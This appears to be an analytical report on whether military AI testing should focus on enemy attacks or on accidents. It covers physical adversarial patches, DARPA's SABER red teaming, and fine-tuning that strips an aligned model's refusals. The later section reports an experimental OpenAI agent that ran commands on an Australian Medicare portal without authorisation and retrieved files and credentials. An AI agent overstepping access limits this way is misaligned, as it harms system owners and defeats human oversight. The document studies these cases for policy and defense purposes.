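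The NSA has expertise in hostile access and secret systems. It is a less obvious choice for deciding how many snowy pictures to give a truck detector, so it matters a lot who writes the tests.

### Security first or reliability first?

Waltzman and Szayna, both of the RAND Corporation, argued in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) that the Pentagon should deal with attacks on machine-learning systems before deploying those systems. Waltzman had managed AI programs at DARPA. They wrote that operators know what developers meant a system to learn but cannot be sure what it did learn. They thought this weakness could not be completely removed, and they expected enemies to probe for it.

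Waltzman and Szayna also drew on the history of cybersecurity, where emergency response teams appeared only after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. They feared that the Pentagon would again treat security as an afterthought. The team it created in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence had no explicit mandate to detect or counter deception of its systems. Waltzman and Szayna wanted response teams to add machine-learning expertise, test systems by attacking them, and accept confidential reports of weaknesses.

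Waltzman and Szayna's examples are weaker evidence for putting enemies first. In the first, an enemy deceives a US tank brigade's vision system into mistaking grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the brigade fires on its own side and loses six soldiers. They say the story is based on an actual event in which the tanks had no such system. The details closely match a night battle in Iraq in February 1991, when American gunners took the flashes of Iraqi rocket-propelled grenades for tank fire. The Iraqis were probably just trying to hit the vehicles in front of them, in which case Waltzman and Szayna based their example of deliberate deception on an accident.

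Their other example is an experiment in which rotating a revolver led a vision system to mistake it for a mousetrap. They call this a type of attack, but a revolver can end up at an odd angle without an attacker.

Tarraf, whose article on brittle algorithms answered the same call for ideas, put reliability first, arguing that a model designed and verified to behave predictably would give an enemy less to exploit. This is persuasive for defects that both noise and attacks can trigger, but reliability doesn't protect a model's training data or stop someone from stealing its source code.

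The practical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Waltzman and Szayna also recommended testing systems continuously during use and giving operators a clear view of the system and a way to override it, all of which help with accidents. For an office with money for only one project, I would start with reliability if the system already made frequent errors in ordinary use, and with security if it worked well but enemies could easily obtain a copy.

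### New names and new priorities

Governments moved toward the language of security in 2025. In February the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud. The government also added a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

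The institute kept working on unintended misbehavior. Its May 2025 research agenda included alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In July it announced the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million. A system can pursue the wrong goal without anyone attacking it, so this work would fit Lin and colleagues' definition of safety better than their definition of security.

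The US change was sharper in tone. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in foreign AI. The center stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies.

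CAISI's later work also covered accidental failures, by counting them as security risks. In January 2026 it asked the public about the security of AI agents. The risks it listed included hostile instructions and poisoned data, but also agents that cause harm without any hostile input because they pursue a misaligned objective.

In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress put cybersecurity and AI in separate subtitles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Under cybersecurity, it ordered a Pentagon-wide policy against threats such as model tampering, hostile prompts and supply chain attacks. Under AI, it ordered a team to develop a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's models, including how well they perform.

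The act also created a steering committee on advanced AI. Its duties include assessing how adversaries may use AI and developing options to counter those threats, and it must report by early 2027, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed priorities more than definitions, and it did not repeal Directive 3000.09. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could refer to AI models or to agreement among offices, but the statement favors speed either way. He listed testing and certification among possible obstacles to rapid deployment. He also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous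 Weapons Rules*.

### Separate fields or one process?

Lin and colleagues want researchers and governments to keep safety and security distinct, because an office that confuses the two may buy the wrong defense.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that anyone managing AI risks should use both perspectives. They point to language models trained to refuse harmful requests, which attackers can still manipulate into answering. The training is a safety measure, and its failure under attack is a security problem. A team that considered only one perspective could miss how the two interact.

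In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), some of the same researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further training on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with many requests it would previously have refused. Further training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

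This matters to the military because the White House has told agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. A contractor who trains a commercial model on maintenance manuals could weaken its safeguards by accident, and a hostile contractor could do so on purpose. The same test after training could detect the weakening in either case, but finding out who supplied the training examples would take a security investigation.

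The two positions are compatible. Qi and colleagues also complain that people use "safety" and "security" inconsistently, and propose common definitions. A military office could keep separate specialists and still require them to review the same system before anyone uses it, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

### What happened to the testing

Unintended misbehavior mostly kept its place in US weapons policy, and DARPA created separate research programs for it. It became less prominent in the names of institutes and in the Pentagon's 2026 priorities. Testers have much of the practical responsibility because they have to find failures whatever the cause, but their position has weakened.

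In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to 46, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes that office responsible for judging whether the ones it oversees have met testing standards. The military services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to check that work independently.

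*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

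In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that loosening the directive quickly could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a host country might then restrict US bases or flights. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause such an incident. Poor testing would therefore increase the risk of accidents and also give an enemy more to gain from an attack, especially one that looked like an accident.

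The Pentagon must notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A Senate proposal would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

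## How much of the danger comes from enemies in practice?

No government appears to have published figures on how often attacks and accidents each make military AI systems fail, though such figures would help anyone dividing a testing budget between the two. The public evidence consists of staged trials, a few wartime deceptions and lists of incidents.

### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

Most research on adversarial examples is done entirely on computers. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested some of the attacks outdoors. The team, which included Andrew Lohn, who wrote *Hacking AI*, imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and radio intercepts. Software would go through the recordings and analysts would check whatever it reported, while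 the enemy would try to keep it from reporting anything.

The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. It trained a small network that classified 73 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Attackers without the model's parameters had to develop their attacks on a model of their own.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
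|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, so secrecy gave little protection. But these attackers could alter every pixel of a digital image, which someone painting a physical object can rarely do. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's practice model was unusually close to the real one.

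They tried two defenses. In one, the military splits its training data three ways, trains three models and keeps two in reserve in case an enemy steals the first. Each model was weaker because it learned from less data. Under attack, the three models were 10 to 12 percent accurate, compared with 18 percent for the single model under the same attack. The other defense scrambled the pixels in a way an enemy would find hard to copy. It made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

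For the outdoor trial, the team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. On some runs, they placed printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. They then tested whether three detectors, each trained on different pictures, could find the vehicle. The team had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, and digital versions had cut detection to nearly zero.

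The printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet, they made two of the detectors register the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. A surveillance aircraft might fly at 25,000 feet and film from 250 kilometers away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at that distance an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which might hide a building but not a moving truck.

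One detector often mistook the Jeep for a building even when there was no attack, probably because the detector was trained on satellite images of towns and the scenery was unfamiliar.

The team also argued that a patch would fail to hide a moving vehicle even if it worked 99 percent of the time. Video has about 30 frames per second, so the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every

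100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds,

which is often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the team acknowledges. In real video, neighboring frames are nearly identical, and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If whole 10-second stretches succeeded or failed together, the detector would find the vehicle about once every 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. A truck can go a long way in that time.

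### Radar and voices

Imaging radar builds a picture from reflected radio pulses. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. Placing a one-foot reflector on each vehicle lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, while placing reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors raised its score to 56.

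Reflectors also draw attention, since bright spots in a radar image usually indicate something man-made. An enemy with a transmitter could instead add false echoes to the image. These might fool people as well as software, so the enemy would have no reason to design a trick that works only on AI.

For radio intercepts, the team tested voice-identification software on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared an adversarial attack that adds faint, carefully computed noise with cruder ways of degrading a recording.

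| Change to the recording | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the computed attack was meant to fool transcription software. It did that well in the team's tests, where the software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward" with no audible change to the recording. But the attack needed full knowledge of the model and did not work over a real radio link. Ordinary radio noise kept the software from transcribing even the unaltered recordings, with no attacker involved.

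Zhang and colleagues were less confident about voices than about pictures. FAKEBOB, a newer attack that did not need access to the model's parameters, could fool speaker recognition through a loudspeaker and microphone 70 to 100 percent of the time. Its designers had tested it in quiet rooms, but Zhang's team thought such attacks might be close to practical use.

### Why hiding seemed hard, and what the study left out

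Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs hard-to-get information and must deliver the pattern physically, without controlling the camera's height or angle. Static or ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and works better. Once the defender notices a pattern, engineers can retrain the model to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers who published them had picked their best examples.

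Combining sensors makes hiding harder still, because radar doesn't detect a printed pattern. To see how such combinations can fail, the team studied a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never worked out where she was going. An enemy who could make a classification keep changing might exploit the same flaw.

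The conclusion does not cover decoys, which the team left out because of limited time and money and its sponsor's preferences. In Arnold and Toner's scenario, the insurgent leader's convoy was hiding from Elendil, but the painted school buses that caused the deaths were decoys.

A decoy also has to fool the detector far less often than a pattern meant to hide someone, which must work in almost every video frame. If frames are independent, as the team assumes, a pattern that works only 1 percent of the time would raise a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. Software that waits for several detections in a row would filter out most of these, and the analysts in RAND's scenario would check the rest. That check might not catch them all, since analysts also checked Elendil's alerts but did so hastily.

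Later research has made close-range attacks look more practical. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a poster that blends into the road surface and makes a car's detectors perceive an object that isn't there. The poster worked on several detectors, and physical tests confirmed the effect. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers used patterns on a phone screen to steer a test vehicle left and right through a planned sequence when it was supposed to drive straight ahead. This worked in both of their test environments. A car passes within a few meters of such patterns, so neither result contradicts RAND's findings about aircraft, but both are more worrying for military ground vehicles.

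### DARPA's field trials

In March 2025 DARPA announced a program to find out how well attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes earlier research as giving an "upper bound" on how effective attacks are, because researchers usually controlled the model's inputs and had access to its parameters. DARPA considered it an open question whether attacks come close to that bound in practice.

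The bound applies only to attacks that somebody has already tried. An enemy who combines methods or invents a new one might do better than any published experiment.

SABER pays for a red team to attack existing military systems in two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. The vehicle will probably have cameras, heat sensors, GPS, radar and laser sensors. In the second, the red team tries to disrupt reconnaissance or strike missions flown by small helicopter-like drones, which will probably have only cameras and heat sensors. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each.

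The red team gets no passwords, model parameters or backdoors in advance. A pattern in a field also has to work despite glare, weather and awkward viewing angles. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) relaxes the limits on advance information. Testers will receive general information about each system, and the experiments will try several levels of access, including full knowledge of the model. The experiments should show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less, which RAND could measure only on small photographs.

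DARPA also counts more routes to failure than it did in GARD. The red team may alter the scene, break into computers, or use electronic warfare to corrupt what the sensors receive, as long as the attack works through the AI. It may therefore steal a model's parameters to design a better pattern, although GARD left such thefts to others. It may also corrupt sensor data to make the vehicle turn, but it may not take over the steering directly. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes the program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

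DARPA scores the red team with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The θs are weights that add to 1. The red team is supposed to raise its score by 40 percent during each exercise.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 15 kilometers per hour, so that P is 0.75. If T and C are both 0.8, the score is 1 / 0.775, or about 1.29. If the red team later causes the same slowdown with T and C at 0.35, the score rises 41 percent to 1 / 0.55, or about 1.82, although the vehicle is no slower. Rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because enemies prefer them, but a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that attacks are doing more damage.

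The score also doesn't show ordinary failures, just as GARD's scores didn't. If a drone completes 50 percent of its missions without an attack and 40 percent with one, P is 0.8. Of the 60 failures in 100 attacked missions, about 50 would have happened anyway. The underlying figures would be more useful than the score, because they would compare the same system in the same terrain with and without an enemy.

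DARPA had awarded at least three contracts by May 2026, worth about $12.6 million in total. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the program, announced a two-year contract for $4 million.

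The first two contracts began in February. If the program has kept to its planned schedule since, the ground vehicle exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. It may never publish the most useful ones, since the exercises involve secret information and DARPA must approve any publication.

### Tires on bombers

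In 2023, satellite pictures showed that Russia had laid car tires on the wings of bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official thought the tires were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would work. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, that tires on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognize an aircraft.

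If that was the purpose, Russia found a way around the problems that RAND described. Tires are cheap and large enough to see from a distance, and using them requires no knowledge of a particular model. A parked bomber doesn't have to carry them anywhere. The tires break up the bomber's outline, which most models that recognize aircraft probably depend on. But no public evidence shows that they ever caused a weapon to miss.

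Six months after Moore's remarks, Bastian (2025) told companies interested in SABER that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The two statements may be compatible, depending on what counts as such an attack. Zhang and colleagues count only AI-based techniques designed to fool classifiers, which excludes tires arranged by hand. Vassilev and colleagues' broader definition of an adversarial example would include the tires if they worked. Under SABER's own definition, changing the physical environment to cause AI errors is an attack on AI. An office could therefore report no such attacks in the war in Ukraine, or many, depending on the definition it used.

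The best-documented deceptions in the war in Ukraine are older tricks. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones spotted the copies and transmitted their positions, and people apparently chose to fire. Both sides have since used many inflatable and wooden decoys.

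These cases show that enemies deceive whatever is looking for them, as armies always have. They are weaker evidence about AI, because outsiders rarely learn whether a person or a program made the mistake. They suggest that testers should begin with cheap methods of deception. A detector that withstands computed patterns may still fail when somebody covers an aircraft with tires, and testing this costs very little.

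### What incident collections count

Public collections of AI failures might seem to offer a direct count of accidents and attacks, but their entry rules largely determine the answer.

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, whether or not anyone intended harm. Most of the evidence comes from news reports. The database includes the Uber crash and the corruption of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. It also includes many cases of fraud with faked voices or videos. These are deliberate, but the criminals are using AI rather than attacking it, so counting every deliberate act as an attack on AI would greatly overstate the number of attacks.

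MITRE ATLAS is a catalog of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies, from one of the organizations that worked on GARD. It includes Tay too, but it excludes accidents such as the Uber crash because they involve no attacker. The number of case studies is not a count of enemy attacks, since some are exercises. In one, MITRE's own testers used physical objects to fool a face recognition system.

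Even a collection that covered both accidents and attacks would distort their ratio if it missed a larger share of one than of the other. Suppose 100 military systems fail in a year, 90 by accident and 10 because of attacks, so that attacks cause 10 percent of the failures. If the collection includes 1 in 10 of the accidents but half of the attacks, it will have 9 accidents and 5 attacks, and attacks will appear to cause about 36 percent of the failures. If it includes half of the accidents but only 1 in 10 of the attacks, it will have 45 accidents and 1 attack, and attacks will appear to cause about 2 percent.

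Public reports could overstate or understate the share of failures that enemies cause. Security researchers like to publish attacks, whereas an army may quietly fix a detector that fails in snow. But when an enemy succeeds in hiding a vehicle, there is nothing to report, because the software never noticed it. Militaries also keep most failures of both kinds secret.

To calculate a failure rate, investigators would also need the number of missions on which the system worked, which neither collection records. Without that number, ten failures could mean an alarming rate of one in ten missions or a reassuring one in 100,000.

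### Why peacetime figures may not last

Armed forces could keep better records themselves, but a low rate of attacks in peacetime would still be weak evidence of how common they would be in a war. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on a model may work only once if the defender discovers it. They estimate that engineers could develop a countermeasure within days or weeks. An enemy with a working attack therefore has a good reason to save it for a war, so peacetime records would contain few attacks even if several countries had them ready.

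The RAND team compares this with the Second World War, when each side repeatedly found ways to defeat the other's radar and radio systems. The side that noticed and responded faster had the advantage. Noticing is the hard part with AI, and Zhang and colleagues say the time it takes can depend on luck and on how often people check the software's work.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides "no evidence" of how it will behave with an adversary present. This is a little overstated, because Ford and colleagues could use a model's mistakes on inputs with random noise to predict roughly how small a crafted change could cause an error.

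War increases the number of accidents as well as attacks. Soldiers take systems to unfamiliar places, smoke and damage change how things look, and people have less time to check. The strike on the school in Minab happened on the first day of a war, and the known error was an outdated record. Even if attacks are much more common in wartime, they may not make up a larger share of failures.

An office can still work out when enemies should become its main concern. As in the calculation for the armed drone under Directive 3000.09, let a and b be the failure rates on ordinary and attacked missions, and q the share of missions attacked. Attacked missions produce more than half of all failures when

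q > a / (a + b).

That drone fails on 0.2 percent of ordinary missions and 20 percent of attacked ones, so the threshold is about 1 percent. If it failed on 5 percent of ordinary missions instead, the threshold would be 20 percent, and an enemy would have to attack one mission in five before attacks caused more failures than fog, dirt and bad labels.

The evidence supports fixing frequent ordinary failures first, such as the detector that mistook a Jeep for a building. It also supports giving computed patterns that hide vehicles from high-flying aircraft a lower priority than decoys, simple camouflage and attacks on ground vehicles at close range. As a system becomes more reliable, the threshold falls, and a larger share of the remaining danger comes from enemies. Ordinary tests can estimate a, and exercises like SABER's can estimate b for the attacks they include. The enemy chooses q, so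 planners should check whether their priorities would still make sense if q rose tenfold in the first week of a war.

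## Where does a system that works against its own operators belong?

Planners who estimate q assume that every mission is either ordinary or under attack. An AI agent can make that distinction less clear by working around limits its operators wanted it to respect, although no enemy is involved and no designer wanted the result.

Sorting by intent makes this an accident, because no person meant it to happen. But an agent that meets an obstacle and tries another route is adapting to the defense, as Eve did in Lin and colleagues' analogy, though without her malice. Suppose a server would accept 1,000 different requests, one of which exposes a flaw. A faulty program that sends one at random has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the flaw, while an agent that tries 500 different ones has a 50 percent chance. An engineer who treated the agent as a source of random errors would badly underestimate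 the risk.

Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief classified systems that work against their operators as failures of assurance, but discussed them in only one sentence, on the possibility that AI systems might resist control. Five years later, the Australian government had to decide what to call a real but milder case.

### A search for skin medicine statistics

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to the company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

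Before dawn on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, quotes OpenAI's description of what followed. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

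OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Its accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its first email to the government, the company reported no evidence that the agent had, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The difference matters to the agency that runs the portal, because anyone who obtained working credentials could use them to get back in.

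OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian systems.

| System | What OpenAI reported | Was it a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, wrote files | Yes |
| Victorian health department | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey statistics | Unclear, because it depends on the agency's access rules |
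| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Queried a public mapping tool, which also returned settings and logs | Doubtful, because the tool itself supplied the credentials |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics, and failed to bypass access controls | No, but there were attempts |

In all four cases the agents were apparently looking for statistics, and the outcome depended partly on how well each site was protected. Classifying the cases by effect would put the Medicare portal and the health institute in different categories, although the agents tried to get past the controls at both.

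OpenAI wanted the Medicare agent to find the spending figure, and the company described the agent as still looking for it while inside the portal. But OpenAI opposed the agent's method. If the training rewarded correct answers without penalizing break-ins, this would be a specification problem under Leike and colleagues' test, like the case of the agent that pushed a box into a corner. An agent that tried to keep its operators from shutting it down would be a harder case, because its aim would conflict directly with theirs.

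### An accident to the company and an intrusion to the state

*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "Our models took actions we did not intend." It also quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said that an agent had "infiltrated" the site and "didn't accept no for an answer". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing what its staff intended, while Albanese was describing what happened to a government server.

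Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had to do much the same work as if a foreign spy had broken in. It had to find the flaw, fix it, and establish what the intruder had read or left behind. OpenAI's good intentions removed none of these tasks, although its records made some of them easier.

Official documents avoided both "accident" and "attack". The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet announced a review of arrangements for an "AI-driven cyber incident", a phrase that identifies the technology but not anyone's purpose. The government's cybersecurity center titled an alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which points to a cause inside the system.

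OpenAI's wording may have affected how quickly officials reacted. The company had recorded the breach internally by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. Its email, about a "security vulnerability", went to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep and began checking whether the vulnerability was real. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had stated in the subject line that an AI agent had already broken in, the news might have reached senior officials sooner, though the choice of inbox would still have caused a delay.

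The case was difficult for criminal law because a crime usually requires a person with a guilty mind. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said the relevant kind of offense would be unauthorized access to or modification of restricted data. He said an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it was at fault. He expected that to be very difficult when the operator had neither directed nor foreseen what the agent did.

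OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### Treating it as an accident

The International AI Safety Report, a survey for governments, separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions and counts loss of control as a malfunction. The Medicare breach is a malfunction under this classification because nobody used the agent to harm Australia. OpenAI's description of unintended actions is consistent with that.

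An organization that follows this approach looks for the cause, corrects it and tells others who might have the same problem. It also has a reason to protect people who report mistakes. Services Australia apparently did not know about the June breach until OpenAI told it 12 weeks later. OpenAI had found the breach only by reviewing old training and test runs after a separate incident in July, and a developer that expects prosecution might search less thoroughly. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses.

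Two Australian academics thought the language of malfunction understated OpenAI's responsibility. Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and he wanted Australia to prosecute the company.

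Walsh's remedy would also have prevented the agent from doing online research, which was the point of the exercise, but OpenAI could have restricted which sites it could reach. The critics' objection is compatible with calling the breach an accident, since a driver who causes a crash by ignoring worn brakes has had an accident and may still be liable for it. The accident view is weakest as advice to the victim, because an agency told only that software had malfunctioned might not think to replace its passwords.

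### Treating it as an insider threat

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. According to The Next Web, he believes an authorized person should always be able to stop a model during a task.

Security agencies use the term "insider threat" even for people who mean no harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition covers insiders who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". An organization can therefore apply the term to a model without deciding whether the model has intentions.

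Suppose an army tells an agent to get spare parts to a base by Friday, and the agent cancels another unit's delivery to free up a truck. An accident investigator would later ask why the agent's training had allowed this. A security officer who thought of the agent as an insider would have asked beforehand why it had permission to cancel other units' deliveries. Removing that permission would also stop an enemy who had hidden an instruction to cancel the delivery in an email to the agent. Treating the agent as an insider is the most useful of the three approaches before anything goes wrong, because it protects against both a badly trained agent and a hijacked one.

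The comparison with employees has limits. Employers rely partly on the fear of dismissal or prosecution, and there is no reason to expect that to work on a model. An employer can also suspend one dishonest clerk and keep the rest. But if 500 copies of a model handle deliveries and one cancels an order it should have left alone, the other 499 probably have the same tendency, and the army may have to choose between stopping them all and accepting the risk.

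In the Medicare case, the agent was an insider only at OpenAI. Nadella's advice would have helped OpenAI restrict it. But the agent was an unknown outsider on the internet to Services Australia, which had no authority over its permissions and no way to stop it.

### Giving it a category of its own

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also suggested that the old categories might not be enough. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to AI cyber behavior, "whether malicious or unintentional".

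The Australian review went further toward a separate category by recommending that the government consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of AI safety incidents including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". A company would have to report what its agent did without first deciding whether the event was an accident or an attack. Such a rule could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

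The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that it would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offense would avoid much of the difficulty that Hattie described, because a prosecutor could examine the company's precautions without having to show that anyone wanted a break-in.

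A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable. Blocking all internet access would have prevented the breach, but a law that required it would rule out most useful agents. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though several are only to consider or explore options. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

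A separate category also creates an excuse. A state that sent an agent to steal data could claim that the agent had acted on its own, much as governments have disputed who steered the drones that landed in the Baltic states. The best evidence would be the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, and the accused state would probably hold both. A reporting law can require a company to keep those records and show them to a regulator, but it would have little force against a foreign intelligence service.

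The category is therefore more useful for reporting than for assigning blame. It gives a developer a deadline and a place to send the report, but until the victim has seen the evidence, it should respond as it would to any other intrusion.

### When a vendor sets the limits

A model may also refuse its operators because its maker intended it to. In early 2026 a dispute over limits set by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, led the Pentagon to apply a legal term centered on sabotage to the company.

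The military was using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The formal notice followed in early March.

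The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system in order to spy on or degrade it. Section 4713 of title 41 is broader because it refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary" and includes people who "otherwise manipulate" a product.

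Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It argued that openly disagreeing about contract terms was not sabotage and that the government was punishing it for its views. It also said it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified networks. The government replied that a company with its own views on acceptable operations might disable its model or change the model's behavior during a war, and that the military could not accept that risk.

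On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under the first statute after finding that Anthropic was likely to win. But on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and later ones may have changed the outcome.

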